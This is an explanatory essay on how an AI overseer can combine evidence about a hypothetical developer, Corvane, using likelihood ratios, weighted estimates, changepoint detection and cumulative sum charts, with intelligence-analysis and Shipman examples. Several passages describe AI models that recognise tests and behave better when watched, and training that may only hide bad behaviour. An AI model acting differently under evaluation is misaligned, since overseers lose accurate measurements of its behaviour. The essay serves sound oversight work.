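Sometimes two reports are stronger evidence together than separately. Edwards's example is a murder in which the suspect is left-handed and the fatal blow came from behind and to the left. Neither fact proves much without the other. The Corvane file would contain a similar pair if the manager who resigned in April had been in charge of the cyberattack test that disappeared in March.

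An overseer can also count its own suspicions as evidence. If a newspaper reports that the regulator has sent Corvane 80 questions, and a board member takes this as fresh evidence of trouble, the regulator's worry is counted twice. The questions may also change what Corvane does. Zlotnick illustrated this problem with President Kennedy's public warnings against putting missiles in Cuba. An analyst could raise the odds that missiles were coming, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to give warnings if they were. But if the warnings stopped the shipment, as Kennedy hoped, they should lower the odds. Zlotnick advised imagining even odds before such an event and judging directly what the odds would be after it.

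### When one report should outweigh the file

Suppose an auditor confirms that Corvane published results for tests it never ran. Perhaps an audit would find this at one failing developer in five, and would reach the same finding by mistake at one sound developer in a thousand. The finding is then 200 times as likely at a failing developer as at a sound one, which makes it about as strong as thirteen independent reports with a ratio of 1.5 each. It alone raises the probability that Corvane is failing from a base rate of 2% to 80%. A confirmed breach of a safety commitment can be just as strong if sound developers almost never commit one. A good audit can also be strong evidence that a developer is sound. If 95 in 100 sound developers pass it and only one in 100 failing developers does, a pass lowers the regulator's probability of failure from 54% to about 1%. An overseer is right to follow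 the latest report in these cases, but the report's strength comes from these ratios and would have been the same had it arrived in January.

Vivid detail doesn't make a report strong evidence. Edwards and five colleagues tried to estimate how probable each of 777 invented intelligence reports would be under various hypotheses, but couldn't, because the amount of detail in a report outweighed everything else. A report of a diplomatic reception where the cake had candied edelweiss is less probable than one that mentions only candied flowers, whether or not war is coming. The detail lowers both probabilities by the same proportion and cancels out of their ratio, so they estimated ratios instead.

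The strength of a reassuring report depends on how easily a failing subject could have produced it. The ratio of 0.5 for November came from assuming that 45 in 100 failing developers and 90 in 100 sound ones would pass. But if Corvane chose the date, knew the questions and moved its best people onto the testing team for two weeks, perhaps 85 in 100 failing developers could pass under the same conditions. The ratio would then be 0.94, and the regulator should lower its estimate only from 54% to 53%. If the evaluator had arrived unannounced and picked records at random, perhaps 5 in 100 failing developers would have passed, and the same favourable report would lower the estimate to 6%. The regulator therefore needs to know how the evaluator arranged the visit as well as what it found.

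Public assurances are usually ones that anyone could give, honest or not. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, but a government would have had reason to say this even if it was secretly shipping missiles. A test result has the same weakness if the AI model can tell that it is being tested.

### When silence is evidence

A missing report counts as evidence only if there was reason to expect one. Suppose Corvane's employees know how to reach the regulator and trust it. Over six months, perhaps 80% of failing developers and 40% of sound ones would have at least one employee complain. The ratio for no complaint is then 20 divided by 60, or about 0.33, which makes it better news than November's evaluation. If hardly anyone at Corvane has heard of the regulator, the figures might be 2% and 1%. The ratio for no complaint is then 0.99, so the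 regulator learns almost nothing from it.

A missing report can also be a warning sign. If Corvane owes the regulator a quarterly risk assessment and none arrives, the regulator should record the absence and assign it a likelihood ratio, as it would for any other event.

Schweitzer noticed that CIA analysts were bad at recording this kind of evidence because they heard about events but almost never heard that things had stayed the same. When it seemed necessary, he added to the list the question of how likely it was that only these events would occur, and be seen, if each hypothesis were true. Fisk gives the example of a week in which the Soviet army called up no reservists. An analyst who expected a call-up before any attack on China, and who expected to hear of it, could lower their estimate of the odds of war. An AI overseer who asks Schweitzer's question would also consider the reports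 that Corvane published on time.

### Where the numbers can come from

Outsiders have watched the few frontier AI developers closely for only a short time. If overseers had followed ten developers for two years each and found no failing test programme, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% a year. At that rate, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in twenty developer-years, assuming the overseers would have noticed any that occurred. They could get a rough range from inspection records in aviation or drug manufacturing, but would then have to argue about how similar AI developers are to companies in those industries.

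Specialists tend to dislike base rates. Heuer (1978), in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*, wrote that the CIA's political analysts were extremely reluctant to treat a country as one case among many, because this meant ignoring too much of what they knew about it. The odds form partly addresses this objection, because the comparison with other cases sets only the starting odds, and everything particular to Corvane comes in through the ratios.

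Ratios are sometimes easier to find than base rates. Schweitzer described how the CIA identified military units in photographs. An interpreter might judge that a group of ten tanks would be visible 90% of the time if the unit was a motorised rifle battalion and 10% of the time if it was infantry, a ratio of 9. These figures began as informed guesses, and the agency later supplemented them with a study of units whose type it already knew. Evaluators could similarly plant known faults in a test programme, or in a model, and count how often their evaluation finds them. That would replace the guess of 45 in 100 for November with a measured figure, at least for faults like the planted ones.

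The overseer will probably have to rely on a panel to assess resignations and missed deadlines. In Schweitzer's procedure, each analyst submitted items, a coordinator merged them into one list, and the analysts then rated every item separately. One item was a remark by Israel's finance minister that the economy was one of "war and scarcity". In a worked example, an analyst puts the chance of hearing that remark at 99% if Israel is planning to attack Syria within 30 days and 80% if it isn't, which raises the probability of an attack from 10% to 12%.

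If nobody can agree on a base rate, the overseer can leave it out and report how far the evidence moves the odds, as Zlotnick suggested. After grouping, the eleven Corvane reports together multiply the odds by about 2.5. Readers can apply that factor to their own starting odds.

### Is this false precision?

The usual objection is that these numbers are invented. People can count poker chips, but the claim that a resignation is 1.5 times as likely at a failing developer is an opinion. Multiplying ten such opinions to get 54% makes the result look like a measurement. Schweitzer, who favoured the method, warned that people are constantly tempted to read more precision into a number than is justified.

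Zlotnick agreed that nobody should take a single set of figures literally, and recommended running the calculation several times with different ones. He also noted that analysts who avoid numbers disagree just as much, but less visibly. The following table repeats the calculation for Corvane, each time with a base rate of 2% and November's evaluation included at 0.5.

| Ratio of each bad report | Ten independent reports | Four independent reports |
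|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 5% |
| 2.0 | 91% | 14% |

The probability could be almost anything with ten independent reports, because a small error in the ratio compounds ten times, but it stays between 2% and 14% with four. The regulator can therefore stop arguing about whether a resignation deserves a ratio of 1.4 or 1.6 and try to find out whether the spring reports had a common cause. This would be hard to see from a memo that called the evidence "concerning".

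I think the reply is right but incomplete, because varying the numbers can't reveal an explanation that nobody has thought of. A regulator who had never considered that a developer might be sound but overstretched could try every ratio between 1.2 and 2 without discovering that possibility. People can also choose numbers to get the answer they want. Schweitzer's analysts occasionally did this when the charts named who made each estimate, and the problem almost disappeared after he removed the names.

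### What happened when intelligence analysts tried it

In a laboratory trial in the 1960s, Edwards trained 34 students in the politics of an imaginary 1975 and gave them 18 scenarios, each with 60 short intelligence reports. The task was to judge how likely several possible wars were compared with continued peace. One group estimated only the likelihood ratio of each report, and a computer combined the ratios. The other groups kept a running judgement in their heads and expressed it as odds, as a probability or as a fair price for insurance against war. The groups largely agreed on which way the evidence pointed. But when the computer reached odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a war, the other groups reached only between 1.9 to 1 and 4.6 to 1.

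This shows that people who combine many weak reports in their heads reach much weaker conclusions than their own ratios imply. It doesn't show that 99 to 1 was correct, because the scenarios had no right answer. The reports were also deliberately unconnected, which suits a method that multiplies their ratios as if they were independent. In a smaller experiment from the same programme that did have a right answer, the combined ratios did far better than the subjects' own running odds and roughly matched the correct calculation, sometimes overshooting it and sometimes falling short. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) proposed the same division of labour for practical use, with people estimating the ratios and a computer combining them.

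Edwards also tested whether the people estimating ratios should see the running total. Those who saw it gave less decisive ratios, apparently because they adjusted the ratios to get a total they liked. Only eleven people took part, so the evidence is weak, but the precaution is easy to take. Corvane's regulator could show its staff the list of earlier reports, which they need to spot overlaps, but hide the current probability.

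Individual ratios can be modest, as they were in the CIA's replay of the Cuban missile crisis. Zlotnick's team gave signs of friction between Cuba and the Soviet Union a ratio of 1 to 1.2, slightly against missiles. They gave 1.5 to 1 to a Cuban's boast that in September his country would be "the buckle" in a belt of bases. Because the sources for the boast were doubtful, the team also gave it a reliability of 0.5, which in their formula reduced the ratio to about 1.2 to 1. For mid-September, the calculation agreed with the official estimate at the time that missiles were unlikely. But it also showed the odds moving quickly towards missiles, which the word "unlikely" alone would have hidden.

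Fisk described a trial conducted before anyone knew the outcome. Each week in September 1969, six CIA analysts estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would attack China that month. Their starting estimates ranged from 20% to 85%. The analysts also rated the week's events, and Fisk's team used those ratings to calculate a second probability for each analyst. For five of the six, the calculated probability of war stayed below the direct estimate throughout, and no war came. The exception was the analyst who had started at 85%, whose calculated probability was always higher than his direct estimate. The result favours the calculation, but any method that leaned towards peace would have done well that month.

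From 1974 to 1976, the CIA used Schweitzer's procedure to issue regular reports on possible North Vietnamese, Sino-Soviet and Arab-Israeli hostilities. The reports correctly indicated that the attacks would not happen, and moved towards that conclusion earlier than the analysts' intuitive judgments did. However, they took three days or more to produce, which was too slow for a crisis. Schweitzer also acknowledged that the method's predictive value would remain uncertain until one of the attacks took place. Zlotnick had already explained that a convincing test would take a long time because surprises are rare and nobody can tell in advance which cases will become one. Overseers of AI developers will have the same difficulty testing their methods.

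According to Heuer, analysts usually began these projects sceptical or hostile and ended by calling the work interesting and well worth doing. Fisk wouldn't claim that the method produced better forecasts, and valued it mainly as a way to record how analysts judged the evidence. Before the 1969 trial, the analysts had accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check because there was no record of what each had considered. Once they had to rate each event, they found that one analyst considered the Soviet premier's visit to Peking that September irrelevant, while another thought it a profound sign that there would be no war.

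## How much should the latest reading count if the subject may have changed?

The odds calculation gives a January report the same weight as a November one, on the assumption that both describe the same thing. For AI developers this is often false. Suppose Corvane replaces its chatbot's model in September and rewrites its safety policy in October. The spring error rates then describe a model that nobody uses any more. If the regulator counts the spring reports at full strength, its conclusion will partly describe a subject that no longer exists. But discarding them all would lose what they showed about the company, which still has most of the same managers and habits.

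### A level that drifts

The simplest model of a changing subject starts with a true level, such as the chatbot's real rate of unsafe answers. Nobody can see this level, and it moves a little at random in each period. Each reading is the true level plus a random error. Statisticians call this the local level model, and Koopman (2020), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting*, illustrates it with a century of data on the Nile. When a new reading arrives, the overseer updates the estimate:

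new estimate = old estimate + K × (new reading − old estimate)

The bracket holds the surprise in the new reading, and K is the share of that surprise the overseer accepts. K ranges from 0, where the latest reading changes nothing, to 1, where the overseer relies on the latest reading alone. This rule is the Kalman filter, which Meinhold and Singpurwalla's *Understanding the Kalman Filter* explains as an application of Bayes' theorem. With a constant K, it is the forecasting method in OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*.

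The right K depends on a single number, r, which is the drift variance divided by the measurement variance. The drift variance is the average squared movement of the true level in one period, and the measurement variance is the average squared error of a reading. After enough readings, K settles at:

K = (√(r² + 4r) − r) / 2

The formula comes from weighing the uncertainty in the old estimate against the uncertainty in the new reading. If the measurement variance is 1, the variance of the estimate just after a reading is K, and drift raises it to K + r by the next reading. The best weight for the new reading is the old estimate's share of the total variance, so K = (K + r) / (K + r + 1). This simplifies to K² + rK − r = 0, and the formula is the positive solution.

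Each new reading multiplies the weight of every older one by 1 − K. A reading's half-life is the number of periods it takes to lose half its weight.

| r | Typical drift in one period | Weight of the latest reading | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A tenth of the typical measurement error | 10% | 6.9 periods |
| 0.1 | About a third of it | 27% | 2.2 periods |
| 1 | As large as the measurement error | 62% | 0.7 periods |

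If the level being measured never drifts, the best estimate is the plain average of all the readings, and if the readings contain no error, the best estimate is the latest one. Most measures of AI systems have some drift and some error, so the latest reading should count for more than it would in a plain average, but the earlier readings should still count.

The first row suits an AI measure whose subject is stable and whose test is crude, such as a small monthly sample of answers from a model that has not been retrained and has the same instructions and mostly the same users. The middle row suits a deployed system whose developer occasionally adjusts its filters while its users slowly find new things to ask for. The last row suits a product that changes every few weeks and that the developer measures with large samples.

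To find r for Corvane's chatbot, suppose it normally gives 5 unsafe answers per 10,000 conversations, and each monthly check covers 10,000 conversations. Chance then gives the count a measurement variance of about 5. If the true rate typically moves by 0.7 per 10,000 in a month, the drift variance is about 0.5 and r is 0.5/5 = 0.1, so the latest check gets 27% of the weight. If Corvane checks 100,000 conversations instead, the rate per 10,000 is measured more accurately, with a variance of 0.5, so r rises to 1 and the latest check gets 62%.

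The choice of K matters most when the readings are changing. Take the five monthly checks from the earlier example, which found 3, 4, 6, 8 and 4 unsafe answers, and suppose the overseer starts from an estimate of 5. After the fourth check, the three weights in the table give estimates of 5.2, 5.7 and 6.9. After the fifth, all three are between 5.0 and 5.2. Board members who favored different weights would therefore have disagreed substantially about the estimate after the fourth check, but hardly at all a month later.

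The table's weights apply to a long, regular record. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, a psychological study that uses the same model, distinguishes an initial weight from the long-run one. If r is 0.1 and the overseer knows nothing at the start, the second reading should get 52% of the weight and the fifth about 30%, compared with 27% in the long run. A gap in the record raises the weight of the next reading because the level has had longer to drift. That weight rises from 27% to 36% after three months without a check, and to 47% after six.

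### Averages lag behind a steady rise

The local level model assumes the level is as likely to fall as to rise. If the level rises steadily, the estimate lags behind it, and the lag settles at (1 − K) / K times the rise in one period. Suppose the chatbot's true rate starts at 5 unsafe answers and rises by one each month, with no measurement error. After a year the true rate is 17. An overseer who uses the 27% weight will estimate 14.4, and one who uses the 10% weight will estimate only 10.4. The plain average of the twelve readings is 11.5.

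A model with a slope removes most of this lag because it estimates how fast the level is changing as well as the level itself. Suppose that five monthly checks of 100,000 conversations each find 4, 6, 7, 9 and 9 unsafe answers per 10,000. The average is 7 and the latest reading is 9. A straight line fitted to the five readings rises by 1.3 a month, which gives an estimate of 9.6 for the present level, higher than any reading so far, and 10.9 for next month. The samples are large enough that chance would rarely produce so steep a slope.

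An overseer can therefore take the whole record seriously and still conclude that things are worse than any single report suggests. This is most obvious with dangerous capabilities. If each of a developer's models has scored higher than the last on a test of hacking skill, the average score is about what a model from a year or two ago would get.

Slopes are less reliable than levels, though. With checks of only 10,000 conversations, the uncertainty on that slope of 1.3 would be about 0.8. A fitted line also keeps rising after the developer has fixed the cause, until new readings bring it down.

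### Sudden breaks

Some changes happen all at once, as when a developer swaps one model for another, a new head of safety arrives, or an evaluator rewrites the test. A smoothed estimate adjusts too slowly to these jumps. If the latest reading gets a weight of 27%, the estimate takes about two periods to close half the gap between the old level and the new one.

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) describes a method for handling such breaks by tracking the time since the last one, called the run length. With each new reading, either the run gets one period longer or a break has reset it to zero. The method computes a probability for every possible run length, so readings from before a likely break lose most of their influence.

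Suppose the chatbot has long given 5 unsafe answers per 10,000 conversations, and this month's check of 10,000 conversations finds 12. Either the rate is unchanged or there has been a break, after which any rate between 0 and 20 is equally likely. A count of 12 is about 14 times as probable if there has been a break. If breaks happen in one month in twenty, this count raises the probability of a break from 5% to 42%. But if Corvane replaced the model this month, the overseer might start at 50%, and the same count would raise that to 93%. A count of 6 would lower it to 25%. Knowing when a developer changed something can therefore matter as much as the reading itself, so the overseer should enter every release in its dated list of events.

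When the test changes, the readings can jump even if the subject hasn't changed. The overseer can correct for this by running the old and new tests on the same model at least once. If the new test finds 3 more unsafe answers per 10,000 than the old one, the overseer can subtract 3 from the new readings and keep comparing them with the earlier record. If nobody ran both tests, the earlier record is much less useful for judging a trend.

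### What carries over

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise safety assessors for treating old evidence as all or nothing after a change. Their example is a self-driving car that has a clean winter record in one city and must now be shown to be safe there in summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. On their worst-case calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off because more winter driving can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

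The car was the same in both seasons, but when software is replaced, it is harder to decide how much the old record should count. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem. Suppose that the old version fails on one request in 1,000 and an assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. If the assessor knows nothing else, the worst-case expected failure rate for the new version is 1 − 0.999 × 0.9, or about 10%, because there is a 10% chance that the new version is worse, and if it is, it might fail on every request. Few overseers need to be that pessimistic, but a small doubt about the new version can outweigh a long record for the old one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reaches a similar result for self-driving cars, where the old version's clean miles count in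 full as evidence about the new version only if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse.

According to Littlewood and colleagues, it isn't necessarily safe to start from the old version's record, even if the new version is certain to be better. Take an invented example in which the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to fail half the time. The new one is perfect if the old one was, and otherwise fails once in 1,000 requests, so it is no worse. Suppose the new version then passes 100 tests. An assessor who used the old version's odds would conclude that it was perfect, because a version that fails half the time would almost certainly fail at least one test. The assessor would be far too confident, because a version that fails once in 1,000 requests would probably pass all 100.

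The same paper describes an older approach that treats a developer's successive systems as products of one development process. Their failure records are then evidence of how good the process is, and only indirect evidence of how good the next system will be. This suggests that AI overseers should identify what each old report was evidence about and keep using the report for as long as that thing still exists.

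| Old evidence | After a new model | After new leadership |
|---|---|---|
| The old model's rate of unsafe answers | Mostly lapses | Carries over while the model is in use |
| Late reports, missed deadlines, ignored staff concerns | Carries over | Carries over in part, until the new managers have a record |
| A hole in the test environment | Carries over until somebody closes it | Carries over until somebody closes it |
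| Earlier models' failure to do something dangerous | Lapses if the new model is more capable | Carries over while those models are in use |

Warning signs from an old model often apply to its successor better than reassuring results do. A more capable successor may succeed at tasks the old model failed, but it can usually still do whatever the old one did, and the developer may have trained both the same way.

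The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice follows a similar logic. It lets a developer skip an independent outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. Apart from negligible differences, the new model must score no higher than the old one on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, a condition that a more capable successor will usually fail. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The Code also requires developers to update a model's safety report if further training, new tools or more computing power materially change what the model can do. A near miss involving a similar model can also require an update.

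Changes of leadership are harder to judge because the new managers inherit staff, deadlines and commercial pressures. At OpenAI, for example, the head of safety was leaving in July 2026 while the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In August the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Then David Robinson, who led its Safety Systems team, left too. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* quotes a post in which he described rapid daily change at the company but was unsure whether it was fast enough.

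An overseer who can't tell whether such changes are for better or worse can still allow for a larger drift. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, lets r vary over time, so that old data lose weight faster in some periods than in others. If r is normally 0.1 and the overseer sets it to 1 for the month in which the leadership changes, the first reading afterwards gets 56% of the weight and the next gets 40%. Within six months, the weight on each new reading is back near 27%.

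The regulator can make the same allowance for Corvane without a numerical series. Suppose its file implies a 17% probability of failing tests before November, and the regulator sees an even chance that a new head of testing has brought Corvane back to the base rate of 2%. The probability is then 9.5%, halfway between the two. November's good evaluation lowers it to 5%, compared with 9% if nothing at Corvane had changed.

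A new policy may also leave behaviour unchanged for some time. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, but the company said that current models did not yet fully reflect the new version (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). Incident rates from before that date therefore still described the models in use.

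### Limits of the model

The weight formula requires a value for r, which an overseer can't estimate well from a dozen readings. This is difficult because, as Piray and Daw (2021) explain in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, drift and measurement error both produce surprising readings. Drift calls for more weight on the latest reading and measurement error calls for less, so a learner who underestimates the error will mistake noise for drift and give the latest reading too much weight.

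With a long enough record, an overseer can tell measurement error from real drift, because a reading that is high by chance tends to fall back the next time, while a real rise tends to last. Koopman's formula for the correlation between one change and the next is −1 / (r + 2), which is −0.48 when r is 0.1 and −0.33 when r is 1. To tell those two values of r apart from the correlation alone, an overseer would need about a hundred readings, or more than eight years of monthly checks. It is quicker to run the same test several times on an unchanged model. This measures the error directly, so the overseer has to guess only the drift, and can try several values of r to see whether the conclusion changes.

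The model also assumes that errors are random and cancel out over time. They don't if the subject behaves differently when watched. Suppose a chatbot gives 9 unsafe answers per 10,000 conversations in normal use, but only 3 per 10,000 in tests, because it recognises most of them. Twelve monthly tests will make the overseer very confident in the wrong figure, whatever weight the latest test gets. The European Commission's chapter lists a model's ability to know it is being evaluated among the possible sources of risk, and requires developers to minimise deception during tests.

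According to the chapter, training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to identify. If the readings improve after such training, the model may be behaving better, or its bad behaviour may only have become harder to detect. An overseer can look for the difference by comparing test results with samples from real use, where there are fewer signs of a test.

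## How can a slow decline be told from a run of bad luck?

The weighted estimate shows roughly where the level is now, but an overseer also has to decide when a rise is too large to be due to chance. Factories faced this problem long before AI developers did. A bottle-filling machine pours a slightly different amount each time, so its operator needs a rule for when to stop the line and look for a fault.

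Walter Shewhart, an American engineer, devised such a rule in the 1920s. The operator plots each reading and raises an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations from normal, where the standard deviation is the typical distance of a reading from the average. Chance alone produces a reading that extreme about once in 370 readings. Bourazas (2026) points out in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides, that the rule has the drawback of ignoring every reading before the current one. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, which instead keeps a running total of small excesses.

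### How the running total works

Suppose Corvane checks 200,000 of its chatbot's conversations every week. At the normal rate of 5 unsafe answers per 10,000, it expects to find 100, with a standard deviation of 10 due to chance. Shewhart's rule would raise an alarm at a count above 130.

For Page's rule, the overseer first standardises the count by subtracting 100 and dividing by 10. The total then changes as follows:

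new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + standardised reading − allowance)

The allowance is usually half the size of the shift that the overseer wants to detect quickly, measured in standard deviations. A common choice is an allowance of 0.5, which suits a shift of one standard deviation, with an alarm when the total passes 5. Here are ten weeks of checks:

| Week | Unsafe answers | Standardised reading | Running total |
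|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 111 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 106 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 113 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 109 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 112 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 107 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 114 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 110 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 111 | 1.1 | 5.1 |

No single week is remarkable. Even the worst count, 114, would be equalled or exceeded by chance in roughly one week in twelve. But the ten weeks together contain 1,101 unsafe answers, more than three standard deviations above the expected 1,000. The running total passes 5 in the tenth week, while Shewhart's rule never comes close to triggering an alarm.

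The allowance keeps ordinary bad luck from building up in the total. In normal weeks the standardised reading averages zero, so the total tends to fall by 0.5 a week, but if the rate has risen by one standard deviation, the total tends to grow by 0.5 a week.

The floor at zero stops a good record from delaying the alarm when the chatbot later gets worse. Without it, fifty normal weeks would take the total to about −25. If the chatbot then got worse by one standard deviation, the total would need about 60 weeks to reach the alarm line, instead of about ten with the floor.

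The running total is also closely related to the odds calculation. If the readings follow a bell curve, each reading minus 0.5 is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that reading is if the rate has risen by one standard deviation than if it is normal. A total of 5.1 corresponds to a ratio of about 164. Bourazas gives a general version in which the overseer adds the logarithm of each new item's likelihood ratio, so the method can also handle reports about conduct. A bad report with a ratio of 1.5 adds 0.41, and an on-time safety report with a ratio of 0.875 subtracts 0.13. The ten bad reports on Corvane would bring that total to only about 4, even if they were all independent.

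### What one good week changes

Suppose the eleventh check finds 95 unsafe answers. The standardised reading is −0.5, which lowers the total to 4.1, below the alarm line. Someone at Corvane will probably suggest that the problem has gone away.

The good week is evidence for that view, because a count of 95 is about 2.7 times as probable at the normal rate as at the higher one. But it only reduces the accumulated ratio from 164 to 60. If the overseer started with a 2% probability that the rate had risen, the good week lowers the probability from 77% to 55%. A chatbot whose true average is 110 unsafe answers a week will still give fewer than 100 in about one week in six.

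The alarm should have started a search for a cause, and a count of 95 doesn't identify one. If Corvane finds that a change to its filters let more unsafe answers through, and reverses it, the overseer has good reason to expect lower counts. If nobody finds a cause, the overseer can keep the inquiry open and watch the total. If the underlying rate is normal, the total should fall by about 0.5 a week and reach zero in about eight weeks. An overseer who closes the inquiry whenever the total dips below 5 may have to reopen it a week later.

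Collecting extra data is often quicker than waiting for it to accumulate. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes a procedure in which the operator samples at a constant rate until the cumulative sum raises an alarm, then gathers data as fast as possible until the alarm clears or the operator stops the process. Corvane could check two million conversations in one week and get as much evidence as it normally gets in ten.

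The chart also helps the overseer find the cause. The change probably began just after the total was last at zero, which in this case was the start of the record, so the overseer can check the dated list of events for a new model or a change of filters at about that time. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives a formula for the new level. For Corvane, this gives 100, plus 5 for the allowance, plus 5.1 for the total divided by ten weeks, or about 110 unsafe answers a week.

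The same chapter recommends starting the total at half the alarm line after a repair, in case the repair hasn't worked. With the line at 5, this "head start" shortens the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, averaging one every 430 readings instead of every 465.

### How long each alarm takes

The textbook chapter also compares the two rules by their average delay, the number of readings between a lasting change and the alarm. The cumulative sum has an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm line at 5.

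| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Latest reading alone | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (average gap between false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

If the chatbot's weekly count rises from 100 to 110 and stays there, an overseer who looks only at the latest reading will take 44 weeks on average to detect the change. The cumulative sum takes ten weeks and raises fewer false alarms. According to Bourazas, Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other chart with the same false-alarm rate detects a shift faster than a cumulative sum tuned to that size of shift.

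For large shifts, checking only the latest reading works slightly better. If the count jumps to 140, Shewhart's rule usually raises the alarm in the first week, while the cumulative sum takes about two weeks. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a blog post from the statistical software maker JMP, puts the crossover at a shift of about 2.5 standard deviations.

A difference of one reading could matter a great deal if the readings are monthly and the chatbot has started to help people make weapons. An overseer therefore needs both rules. Factories often run both charts on the same data, though this causes more false alarms. With the settings in the table, the two together would raise at most about one false alarm every 200 readings.

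An overseer can also set an alarm on the weighted estimate. The textbook chapter shows that if the latest reading gets 20% of the weight, the delays are almost the same as for the cumulative sum.

These delays hold only if the overseer knows the normal level. An overseer who takes Corvane's normal count to be 100 and watches only for rises should get a false alarm about every 18 years. If the true normal count is 103, false alarms come every two years, according to an approximate formula in Bourazas's slides. An overseer who has estimated the normal level from ten weekly checks could easily be wrong by three.

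They also assume that chance affects each reading separately, which is often untrue. A news story may lead thousands of people to ask a chatbot about poisons for several weeks, which would raise all the readings from that period. In Bourazas's example, a chart that should raise a false alarm every 200 readings raises one every 38 if half of each departure from normal carries over to the next reading. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the one before and chart only the prediction error.

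### The doctor whose patients died too often

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered his patients. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. After his arrest in 1998, statisticians tried to work out when a cumulative chart would have raised an alarm.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, used a method closely related to Page's to compare the number of deaths from 1979 to 1997 among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over with the number expected. The alarm came in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the source of the data and on whom they compared him with.

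The earlier date is the famous one, but Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) stressed in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that Shipman was only theoretically detectable then, because nobody had data on death rates for individual doctors. The alarm would also have come too late for many families, since a woman he killed just after it, in January 1986, was his 65th known victim.

The researchers behind these results knew the doctor was guilty. The inquiry also needed to know how many innocent doctors would trigger the same alarm, so it commissioned Paul Aylin and his colleagues at Imperial College London to find out. Their paper, *Following Shipman* (2003), charted the annual deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors even after the team adjusted for the patients' ages, so the team allowed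 for more variation than chance alone would produce.

When the alarm was set to detect a rise of two standard deviations, 33 doctors triggered it, including Shipman. The team calculated that this setting would detect 97% of doctors with such a rise, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. When it was set for four standard deviations, 12 doctors triggered it, again including Shipman. According to an estimate in a witness document from the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British inquiry into the deaths of babies at a hospital, this stricter alarm would have sounded about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about him.

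Five of the other eleven doctors worked in West Sussex. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined the year in which each had crossed the chart's threshold. After adjustment for age and sex, their patients' death rates were between 45% and 139% above the county average, so the chart had correctly detected unusually high mortality. But the doctors with the highest death rates also had the highest proportion of deaths in nursing homes. Two experienced doctors read the records of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor practice. In 39 cases the records contained too little information for either reviewer to say that they would have signed the death certificate.

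Billett and colleagues concluded that the five doctors simply had many nursing-home residents on their lists. They cautioned that care in nursing homes can be poor, so a nursing-home effect doesn't prove that all the deaths were unavoidable. A similar caution applies to any innocent explanation of this kind. The investigation was slow and expensive, although it covered only one year for each doctor.

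The odds calculation shows that an alarm proves little in these circumstances. At the stricter setting, 11 of 1,008 presumably innocent doctors crossed the line, or about 1.1%. Even if every murderer would cross it, an alarm's likelihood ratio is only about 92. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors. If one of them is a murderer, an alarm raises the probability that a particular doctor is the murderer to about one in 300. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommended the charts as a screening tool, followed by cautious steps to find out why a doctor had crossed the line.

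As with the nursing home, a change in the mix of cases can make an AI system look worse when it hasn't changed. Suppose Corvane's chatbot gives 14 unsafe answers per 10,000 medical conversations and 4 per 10,000 of any other kind. If a tenth of its conversations are medical, the overall rate is 5 per 10,000. If a hospital group signs up and the medical share doubles, the overall rate rises to 6, and the weekly count goes from 100 to 120. That shift of two standard deviations would make the cumulative sum raise an alarm in about four weeks. The overseer can avoid this by recalculating the expected count each week from the mix of conversations, much as the statisticians adjusted for the ages of patients. This adjustment doesn't settle whether the chatbot's rate of unsafe medical answers is low enough for use in a hospital.

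### Large thefts and small ones

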